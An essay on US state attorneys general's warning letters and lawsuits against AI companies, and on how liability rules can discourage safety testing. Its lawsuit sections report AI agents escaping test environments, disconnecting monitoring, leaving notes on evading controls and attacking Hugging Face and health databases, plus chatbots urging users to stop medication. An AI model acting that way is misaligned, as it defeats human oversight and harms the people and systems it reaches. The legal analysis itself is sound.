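> To the chief executive of Example AI: Version 4.2 of your assistant, on your website and in your phone app, sometimes agrees with users who plan to stop taking prescribed medicine. Between November 2 and 13, 2026, we ran 1,000 conversations of 40 messages each, in which a user says they feel better and intend to stop. In 124 of them (12.4%, plus or minus about 2 points), the assistant endorsed the plan and did not suggest speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. Two physicians checked 200 of the scores. Suddenly stopping some medicines, including epilepsy drugs, can cause serious injury or death. Version 4.1 failed in 3% of the same conversations, so a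 lower rate is feasible. We enclose the conversations, the scoring rules and the settings we used. Within 15 working days, please tell us whether you can reproduce the result, what you believe causes it and how you will warn users in the meantime. Within 60 days, please bring the rate below 4% on both the enclosed test and a second set we are keeping private, without making the assistant refuse ordinary questions about medicines. Please also check for closely related failures, such as endorsing a change of dose, and repeat the test before you release any later version.

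## Official warnings to AI companies and what followed

US officials' real warnings to AI companies have mostly been much less precise than that invented notice. In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general warned 13 companies that their chatbots' flattery and falsehoods might be breaking the law. By the end of November 2026, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI. AI companies added protections for teenagers over the same period, but they also faced private lawsuits, new laws and bad press, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. Florida signed the December letter but did not mention it when it sued OpenAI six months later.

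### The first letter and the FTC's questions

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal documents showing that Meta had permitted its chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with eight-year-olds. These documents were strong evidence of what Meta knew about its own product, but they were no evidence about the products of Apple or Anthropic, which received the same letter.

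In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which lets it require answers from companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. The orders therefore gave the companies little notice of any fault. But a company's answers could show what it had found in its own tests, which would be better proof of actual knowledge than a letter from an outsider.

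### What the December letter asked for

The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the second letter, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They sent it to 13 listed recipients, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The list includes both Luka and its companion chatbot, Replika, so it covers 12 companies.

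The Attorneys General (2025) named two failures, sycophancy and "delusional output". They described sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, and defined delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including a chatbot's claims to be human. The second definition covers an invented court case, a wrong date, and a chatbot telling a user "They are killing me, it hurts". No developer could promise to eliminate all of these, and reducing one might not reduce the others.

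The attorneys general linked chatbots to six deaths, and to poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalizations for psychosis. They also described a chatbot that told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents.

Most of this evidence came from news reports, lawsuits and a campaign group's research on Character.AI, the chatbot app run by Character Technologies. The attorneys general said many of their offices had received similar complaints but described none. They named no model version and gave no failure rate, so an engineer at Microsoft or Perplexity would have had nothing to reproduce.

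In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general also cited the company's own account, published on its website in May 2025, of what it had missed about sycophancy in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. After publishing that account, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

The attorneys general cited legal duties to warn users of risks, to avoid selling defective products, to refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They added that it might be criminal in some states for a chatbot to encourage a crime or suicide, and that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal. They also said that developers must keep looking for harmful outputs after release and correct them.

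They then asked for 16 safeguards, several of which went well beyond fixing the two failures:

- Before release, companies should test for sycophantic and delusional outputs, publish the results, and let independent researchers evaluate the model and publish without the company's approval.
- In the product, a warning about harmful outputs should stay permanently on the screen where the user types, and conversations should suit the user's age.
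- After a failure, companies should notify the users exposed to it, log the incident publicly, and recall the product if they can't stem dangerous outputs.
- Inside the company, named executives should be responsible for these failures, and decisions about safety should be separate from decisions about revenue.

The companies had 38 days, until January 16, 2026, to confirm that they would adopt the safeguards, but most of the safeguards had no completion date. The attorneys general asked the companies to email their replies to four state lawyers and did not ask them to publish the replies. If a state wants outsiders to judge whether its notice worked, it needs to publish which companies replied and what they agreed to do.

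### What legal force it had

The attorneys general wrote that they "insist" on changes, but they did not order any. Their letter says that the companies "should" adopt the safeguards and that failing to do so "may" violate state law. An attorney general who wants to fine a company has to take it to court.

In this respect the letter resembles an FDA warning letter, and its cautious wording would likewise make it hard for a company to challenge. The letter also lacks the pressure that comes from the FDA's power to withhold approval of a drug maker's next product. Its request for recall procedures does not create a duty to recall, which generally requires a government order.

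The letter could still matter in a later lawsuit. A company that received it would struggle to deny knowing that officials had linked chatbots to suicides and psychosis. The information might also trigger a duty to warn existing users, or at least to investigate. But its value as evidence depends on how closely the later harm matches what the attorneys general described. The match is very close if a chatbot tells a child to stop taking medication, but only the broad phrase "delusional output" fits if an adult loses money on a chatbot's tax advice.

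### Letters about one company

Later letters were narrower. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about a single, publicly visible failure of one product: Grok was making sexualized images of real people. xAI had already announced restrictions by then, so the letter can't have prompted them.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had been "on notice of the risks" before the break-in. They cited as evidence press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If accurate, those reports are more useful evidence than a general warning, because they concern the same company and much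 the same danger.

The August letter also had more legal weight than the December one. It listed 11 kinds of records for OpenAI to preserve, including any staff complaints about the safety of testing. If OpenAI destroyed such records and a lawsuit followed, a court could penalize the company. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, though OpenAI was free to refuse without a court order.

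### From letters to lawsuits

The first state lawsuit came before the December letter's deadline of January 16, 2026. On January 8, Kentucky, which had signed the letter, sued Character Technologies, which had received it.

On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state's prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the ChatGPT conversations of a man who killed two people at Florida State University. A group of states also issued a subpoena in June, a legal demand for information that, unlike the letters, a court can enforce.

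On October 14, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and there were far fewer of them than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September. Texas followed in October, suing OpenAI and Altman and alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

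| State | Company sued | Date | Signed December 2025 letter | Signed August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character Technologies | January 2026 | Yes | No |
| Florida | OpenAI | June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana | OpenAI | October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| West Virginia | OpenAI | October 2026 | Yes | No |
| Kansas, Nebraska, Texas | OpenAI | October 2026 | No | Yes |
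| Arizona | OpenAI | October 2026 | No | No |
| California | OpenAI | November 2026 | No | No |

Signing the December letter poorly predicted which states would sue OpenAI. Six of the 38 states that signed later sued, compared with five of the 12 that did not sign. Signing the August 2026 letter predicted this much better. Seven of the 14 signatories other than Florida, which had already sued, filed suit by the end of October. Only three of the 35 states that did not sign have sued.

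The August letter may not have caused those suits. A state that is already preparing to sue has a good reason to demand that the company keep its records, while adding a name to a letter with 41 others takes an attorney general almost no effort. Either way, a company has more reason to worry about a demand to keep records than about a signature on a joint letter.

### How the states plead knowledge

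Florida relies mainly on a state consumer protection law that prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Unlike the FTC in a penalty-offense case, Florida does not need an earlier order or proof of actual knowledge, so a formal notice is much less useful to it.

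The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The maximum penalty would be $10 billion if a court counted each of one million users as one violation, but $200,000 if it counted 20 misleading advertisements.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) draws its evidence of what OpenAI knew mostly from OpenAI itself. The company acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida alleges that in 2024 OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to one week to beat a Google release, and that Altman overruled employees who wanted more time. Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2025 admission that GPT-4o's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

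The complaint does not mention the attorneys general's letters. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's announcement of the suit, Uthmeier accused OpenAI of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company. The outside warnings in the complaint are academic studies, press reports and an open letter from former employees of AI companies.

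Florida did not explain why its complaint omits the letter, but there are some likely reasons. Most of the deaths and injuries in the complaint happened before December 2025, and a letter can't prove what a company knew before receiving it. The letter was also an accusation by the state, which a jury would probably find less convincing than a company's own report. Under a "should have known" standard, Florida also may not have needed the letter. But the letter would have been relevant to several 2026 killings in the complaint, and Florida could still use it at trial.

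One of Florida's claims does require actual knowledge. It accuses OpenAI of breaching the federal rules on collecting personal information from children under 13, which apply to a general service like ChatGPT only if the company actually knows it is dealing with such a child. Florida argues that OpenAI must know because of the "widespread reporting on this subject". After *Sulyma*, reporting that OpenAI could have read is weak proof of what it actually knew. A letter identifying specific accounts used by ten-year-olds would be far stronger proof.

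Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states allege in the October suits that both the harm to teenagers and the danger from agents were foreseeable. Iowa cites earlier lawsuits by parents, according to Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Bird, Iowa's attorney general, also quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman was making an argument about freedom and progress, but a lawyer could use the remark as evidence that OpenAI expected its product to hurt people.

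California's case is about testing. In the introduction to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". As support, the complaint cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

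California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office, which had issued subpoenas, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, the company otherwise handed over little beyond public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the office, with its subpoena power, learned a figure that the 15 attorneys general who wrote in August had not gotten from newspaper reports.

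### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for young users, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, which it said many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and asked the states to work on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its objection to being singled out is fair, since rival chatbots are sycophantic too, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI knew about the danger.

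OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July break-in. That could be true even if there were 80 losses of control, as long as most were minor. California disputes that most were minor, and alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

No court has yet tried the states' allegations against OpenAI. The early ruling in Garcia's private suit is still one of the few indications of how a judge might treat a chatbot as a product.

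### What changed in the products

The attorneys general sent their first letter on August 25, 2025, and the Raine family sued OpenAI the next day. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. The dates alone don't show whether the letter or the lawsuit mattered more, and OpenAI may have been planning the controls before either. Florida objects that the controls work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's.

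Character Technologies went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. This was a bigger change than most of the safeguards in the December letter, which came six weeks later.

The clearest change after the deadline came in August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of these protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product. Fortune reported that all the incidents in the October lawsuits may predate ChatGPT for Teens, but the states doubt the new version is any less dangerous.

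OpenAI's public description of its protections overlaps only slightly with the December demands. The attorneys general had asked for conversations suited to the user's age, which OpenAI says it provides. OpenAI also lists parental controls and break reminders, which were not among the demands. Its statement about the lawsuits did not mention the more burdensome requests, such as a permanent on-screen warning or a recall procedure.

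There is some evidence that newer models are less sycophantic. In the Stanford-led test on real conversations, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior about a third as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, two months after the deadline. But it had begun working on the problem by April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering update, so much of the improvement may have come before any attorney general sent a letter.

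### Other pressures on the companies

OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits. Unlike a warning letter, a family's suit can lead to damages and force a company to disclose internal documents.

New laws took effect around the same time as the deadline. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. A company that added such features that month may simply have been obeying the law. Newer statutes also give attorneys general more grounds to sue. Nebraska's case against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

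In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The case was not about chatbots, but it involved the same kind of plaintiff, often the same kind of law, and the same concern about children. In the studies of workplaces and paper mills, other firms improved after a regulator penalized one of them, and any AI company could see what had happened to Meta. The settlement probably came too late to influence the design of ChatGPT for Teens, which appeared the same month, but the trial and the claims behind it had been public for much longer.

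The letter's effect is even harder to isolate because the attorneys general sent it to almost every large American chatbot company on the same day, leaving no similar group for comparison. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not receive the letter and releases its models for download, so researchers could compare its older and newer versions with those of the recipients. But one foreign company is a poor control group, and only a large change would stand out.

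The letters may have helped in ways that product changes don't reveal, such as by strengthening safety staff's position inside a company, but they did not end the failures they described. The evidence that a single notice to a developer works is so far no better than it was for the FDA's letters to supplement companies, where researchers could at least buy the product and test it for the named ingredient.

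In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because Replika had no way of checking their ages. Luka later introduced age checks. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million for the original violations and found that the new checks were still deficient. The binding order produced a specific change, which no one can show for the American letters, but two years later the fault was only partly fixed.

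### The prosecutors' letters on gun violence

Twenty-one state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, about chatbots that help people plan shootings, and asked for meetings. The signatories included all five New York City district attorneys, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Unlike the 2025 letters, theirs also went to DeepSeek and Snap.

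These letters concern one hazard and make requests that an outsider could check. The prosecutors want chatbots to refuse to explain how to build an untraceable gun or buy one without a background check. If a user shows an interest in firearms and an intention to hurt someone, the chatbot should switch to a crisis procedure that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role-play. A tester could make that claim and count how often the chatbot leaves the crisis procedure. To test for "delusional output," a tester would first have to decide which falsehoods to include.

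The prosecutors also identified gaps in OpenAI's written rules. The company bans using ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use" but does not mention firearms specifically, and no policy requires it to alert the police when a user plans to harm others. The December 2025 letter had asked each company to publish a protocol on whether and when it would report threats of violence. A protocol that left every decision to the company's own judgment could meet that request, so OpenAI may have complied with the earlier letter and still fall short of the new one.

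Most of the signatories are criminal prosecutors, and many crimes require proof of what the accused knew or intended. A letter could therefore matter more in their cases than in Florida's consumer protection suit, where "should have known" is enough. But proving that a company committed a crime through its chatbot's words would be far harder than proving that it received a letter. Florida's criminal investigation may be the first test of whether prosecutors can prove such a crime.

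The letters are too recent to have changed anything. Researchers can therefore measure how chatbots respond to these requests now and repeat the test in six months, an opportunity they missed in 2025.

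## How liability for knowledge can discourage testing

Florida built much of its case against OpenAI on the company's own reports and admissions, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have written fewer of them. If knowing about a fault makes liability worse, a developer may prefer not to test for it, or not to record or publish the results. A developer can't refuse a notice, but it can avoid learning more than the notice contains. The behavior of chemical manufacturers and hacked companies is consistent with this concern. The evidence about AI developers is thinner and mixed.

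### Chemicals that nobody tested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. *Toxic Ignorance* (Environmental Defense Fund, 1997) found that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce.

Wagner, a law professor, partly blamed the lack of testing on the rules for injury lawsuits, which she thought gave manufacturers "immunity for ignorance". A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, because it knows the ingredients and can often keep them secret. If the manufacturer does none, the lawsuit will probably fail.

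The rules also impose what Wagner called a penalty for knowledge, because a study that finds a danger gives the injured person's lawyers evidence they would otherwise lack. Some states protect a manufacturer whose research was state of the art. But the injured person usually chooses where to sue, and the company's own studies can count against it if a jury decides that the research fell slightly short.

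The lack of research fits this theory but doesn't prove it, because testing is expensive and companies might have done little of it even without the threat of lawsuits. Wagner also blamed failures in markets and regulation. Wagner (2004) later argued that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests they are doing harm.

Wagner limited the 1997 argument mainly to harms that take years to appear, because the cause of an immediate injury is easier to prove. AI failures can cause both kinds of harm. When an agent breaks into a server, the records will often show what happened. Proving that months of conversation with a chatbot caused a psychosis may be as hard as proving that a solvent caused a tumor, and the developer holds most of the conversations researchers would need. Developers are therefore probably most tempted to stay ignorant about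 delusions and emotional dependence.

### When testing stops paying

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for a fault. There is a 30% chance that the model has the fault, and a faulty model has a 20% chance of causing harm for which the developer must pay $100 million in compensation. In millions of dollars:

- Without a test, the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6.
- A test costs 1. If it finds the fault, a fix costs 5 and leaves 40% of the risk, so the developer can still expect to pay 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 in compensation. The total is 1 + 0.3 × (5 + 8) = 4.9.

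Testing is cheaper, so the developer tests. If courts add $100 million in punitive damages whenever a fault the developer knew about causes harm, the risk that remains after the fix costs $16 million instead of $8 million, and testing costs 1 + 0.3 × (5 + 16) = $7.3 million. The developer then saves $1.3 million by not testing, but the expected harm to its users rises from $2.4 million to $6 million.

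If developers that never tested had to pay half of the extra sum, not testing would cost 0.3 × 0.2 × 150 = 9, and testing would again be cheaper.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | 6.0 | 4.9 | Testing |
| Punitive damages for known faults | 6.0 | 7.3 | Not testing |
| The same, with half for untested products | 9.0 | 7.3 | Testing |
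| Punitive damages for known faults, with a perfect fix | 6.0 | 2.5 | Testing |

This result depends on the fix being imperfect. A developer that could remove the fault completely would never pay punitive damages for it, however large they were. In this example, when only known faults lead to punitive damages, testing saves the developer money if the fix removes at least 71% of the risk. Fixes for AI failures often remove less than that. The safeguards that Anthropic tested in 2025 against hidden instructions stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

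The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a developer that responds properly to a known fault may well avoid punitive damages. Testing would still be cheaper than not testing if juries awarded the extra $100 million in fewer than 46% of such cases.

Companies that test too little can also face punitive damages. Bruce's *Avoiding product liability claims* describes *Hopkins v. Dow Corning*, in which a woman with silicone breast implants won $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the awards, saying that the manufacturer had rushed development, tested inadequately and ignored what it knew about health problems. Because the manufacturer had some knowledge of the problems, the case doesn't show how a court would treat a company that had no such knowledge.

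But the example also assumes that every injured user can prove what caused the harm. If only half the users of an untested product could prove it, not testing would cost $3 million, and testing would not pay even without punitive damages. When harms are hard to trace, Wagner's "immunity for ignorance" may therefore discourage testing more than punitive damages do.

### Investigations without a final report

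The best evidence of how companies behave comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what companies do after a hack. Lawyers often run the response because courts may treat experts' findings as confidential if a lawyer hired the experts.

The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend better defenses, and restricted who at the company could see the findings. Increasingly, they asked for no final report. They also frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* notes that lawyers also interfered before attacks, trying to prevent risk assessments that marked glaring vulnerabilities, for instance with red labels.

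Interviews can't show how common these practices are. They are also better evidence that companies avoid creating records than that they avoid investigating, since the hacked companies did hire investigators. Missing records could still do a lot of harm at an AI developer, because the people testing next year's model need to know exactly how this year's model failed.

Courts have become more skeptical of claims that such reports are confidential, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*. The law firm suggests that companies consider managing who receives updates on an investigation and how. Weaker confidentiality may therefore lead companies to write fewer documents instead of being more open.

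Lawsuits can also make companies take more care. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* reports that medical device makers introduced new products more slowly while they were being sued. The products they introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems, and the companies seemed to put more resources into safety technology. Later devices might have been safer anyway, but these results do not suggest that the companies had stopped looking for dangers.

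### Making ignorance expensive

The simplest remedy is constructive knowledge, which means the law treats a developer as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have found. The developer then gains little by skipping the test. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its flaws, as the industry's standard of care. A developer that did none would look careless beside its competitors. The drawback is uncertainty, because once an injury has happened, a jury may find it obvious which test the developer should have run.

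Criminal law is stricter about deliberate ignorance. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) explains that courts may treat people who deliberately try to avoid learning that their conduct is criminal as if they knew, since people could otherwise benefit from staying ignorant. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that a developer avoided a test on purpose if it had spent its testing budget on something else.

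A court can go further and disregard what a company knew or could have known. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.*, New Jersey's highest court indicated that asbestos producers could be liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time. Under that rule, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant, or by taking care when no test could have revealed the danger. The same court allowed evidence about the state of knowledge in a later case.

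A separate duty to test would address the problem directly, but American courts have often refused to create one. Bexis, a contributor to the Drug and Device Law blog, lists decisions going back to 1972, when Iowa's supreme court reversed a verdict over a rope sling and said that testing mattered only if there was substantial evidence of a defect. Under these decisions, a failure to test matters only as part of an ordinary claim about a product's design, manufacture or warnings.

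Wagner's 1997 proposal would have changed this for toxic products. If a manufacturer had not carried out and published minimal tests, a court would presume that its product had caused the harm. The injured person would need to show only that the tests were missing, that they had been exposed to the product, and that it might have caused their serious illness. A manufacturer whose comprehensive tests found little risk would be immune from suit, even if later research proved the product harmful. Companies would have five to ten years to prepare.

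Both parts of the proposal have drawbacks. Immunity leaves later victims without compensation. The minimum testing might be only one or two short laboratory studies, and a company with a worrying first result would have no duty to investigate further. Wagner accepted this because a more refined standard would be harder to make clear. A fixed minimum would have another weakness for AI, because a model may recognize the test. If immunity depended on finding little risk, it would rarely apply to a chatbot, since thorough testing nearly always turns up failures.

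*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

### Protecting honest findings

Another approach is to limit how a company's knowledge can be used against it. Taylor (1993), in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, warned that companies might avoid safety research to escape punitive damages, and proposed a privilege that would shield their research when an injured person seeks those damages. But the injured person could then lose the best evidence of what the company knew.

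Schwarcz and colleagues would limit that loss by combining protection with disclosure. Documents from an investigation would be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. An AI developer could similarly disclose its test methods and failure rates while keeping its engineers' discussions confidential. This would fit well with mandatory incident reports, but it could still hide important evidence. In the Pinto case, Ford would have had to disclose its crash tests but perhaps not its managers' decision to put off cheap improvements.

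The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues want for outside researchers doesn't have this drawback, because it adds to the evidence instead of restricting its use.

*Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, already protects repairs by preventing an injured person from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a product while being sued over it. A court may still admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies it.

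The protection is weak for products that change every few weeks. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to stop taking a medicine in February, the developer retrains the model in March, and the new version harms a second user in the same way in June. The first user can't use the March repair to prove fault, but the second can, because the rule covers only changes made after the injury in the lawsuit, according to the committee notes in the US Code (2010). But the repair could help either side in court, since it shows that the developer knew of the problem and tried to solve it.

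The rule may not cover the test that revealed the fault, either, because a test does not by itself make an injury less likely. Some states also give less protection. California has a comparable rule, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) its highest court refused to apply it to strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove negligence. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 allows courts to admit a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer as proof that the defect existed. A developer that warns a Texas customer may therefore create evidence against itself, although staying silent could breach its duty to warn.

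### Warnings about everything

Fear of liability can also lead a company to disclose so many dangers that nobody can tell which ones matter. Risk warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read. They cover "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as well as the chief executive's reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

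Investors can sue a company over a risk that its share prospectus left out, but not over one that it disclosed deep in the document. A developer that received thousands of notices about its chatbot would have a similar reason to add a sentence to its terms of use for each one. The *Walters* ruling suggests that such disclaimers can be legally useful, even if users learn little from them about any particular danger.

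Officials can reduce this problem by sending fewer notices, starting with the most serious failures, and asking developers for a lower failure rate. A new disclaimer would not lower that rate, which outsiders can measure.

### What AI developers disclose

In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, relying heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a remark Sam Altman made in 2015 about the end of the world. It also quotes Anthropic's amended share filing, then only days old, in which the company raised the possibility that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements show that the companies took the general danger seriously, but a failed test would be much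 stronger proof that a company knew about a particular fault.

In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in October that company lawyers would push hard to "tone down the candor". They said the companies would likely defend themselves by arguing that they had often spoken about the dangers and had taken pains to protect users. They gave no example of a developer that had canceled a test or withheld a result for legal reasons. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting such a decision, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

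The signs are mixed. California alleges that OpenAI gave the state's investigators little beyond public information, but withholding records is different from not creating them. Anthropic published detailed accounts of its models' break-ins in September and October 2026, months after Florida sued OpenAI, even though state officials could use those accounts against Anthropic.

Some of the lawsuits may discourage safety claims more than safety tests. Neely (2026) points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. A company can avoid that accusation by testing its claims before it makes them, or by making fewer claims.

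Neely also describes an arrangement that makes findings harder to suppress. Anthropic has given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain categories of information, which Anthropic defines, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. The eight states' suits against OpenAI are unlikely to have prompted the arrangement, because Anthropic announced it in the same week that the suits were reported. Anthropic had already signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with outside evaluators.

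## Ways to make AI failure modes legally known hazards

METR can examine Anthropic because Anthropic invited it to. A developer that doesn't invite outside review has to answer for a documented failure only if a law requires it to. In the United States, state consumer protection law is currently the most useful for this. European law goes further for the largest models. Neither provides an official list of AI failure modes with deadlines for addressing them, but several bills in Congress contain parts of one.

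### What the FTC's old orders can reach

Of the five recent penalty-offense notices on the FTC's website, three could apply to AI companies:

- The notice on product claims could cover a developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers without evidence.
- The notice on endorsements could cover a company that used a model to invent customer reviews.
- The notice on confidential information could cover a company that collected users' health details for one purpose and then used them to sell advertising.

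All three concern what a company says or what it does with data. No old order rules against a chatbot telling someone to stop taking insulin. The FTC might fine the developer for advertising the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice, but the developer could then withdraw the advertisement without changing the model.

To get an order about a failure mode, the FTC would have to litigate a new case to the end in its own system. Its AI cases tend to settle, and a settlement can't support penalties against other companies. Workado, for example, claimed that its software for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC put the figure at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch, yet the proposed order included no fine. In December 2025, the FTC reopened its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and vacated the settlement order, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports. Since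 the *Intuit* ruling, a court may overturn even a litigated order about deceptive advertising.

The FTC also seems reluctant to bring such a case. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the agency still pursues false claims about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do.

### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires platforms to remove an intimate image published without a person's consent, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of receiving that person's removal notice. Platforms had to have a procedure for handling these notices by May 19, 2026. The next day, the FTC wrote to 12 companies about possible violations and asked for their plans, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

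The request concerns one image, much as Holmen's complaint concerned one false story. X would have to take down a picture that Grok made, but could still let Grok make another. The law also applies mainly to sites where users post material, so a separate image-making app might not be covered.

### State consumer protection law

A state attorney general can challenge a practice as unfair even if nobody advertised anything. In many states, a practice is unfair if it causes serious harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A high rate of dangerous medical advice could itself meet that test.

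An attorney general could therefore send a precise notice, like the hypothetical one to Example AI, and treat later failures of the same kind as willful. In Florida, where "should have known" is enough to prove willfulness, the notice would mostly affect the size of the penalty a judge thought fair. It would matter more in a state that defines willfulness strictly. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without proof of willfulness.

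Some states also give legal effect to a notice from an ordinary customer. Before suing under Massachusetts' consumer protection act, customers generally must send the company a letter describing the practice and the injury, then wait 30 days. If the company knowingly broke the law, or refused in bad faith to make a reasonable offer, the court must at least double the damages. Under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a company can avoid damages by correcting the problem within 30 days of the notice. That act covers only things people buy or lease, so it probably excludes free chatbots.

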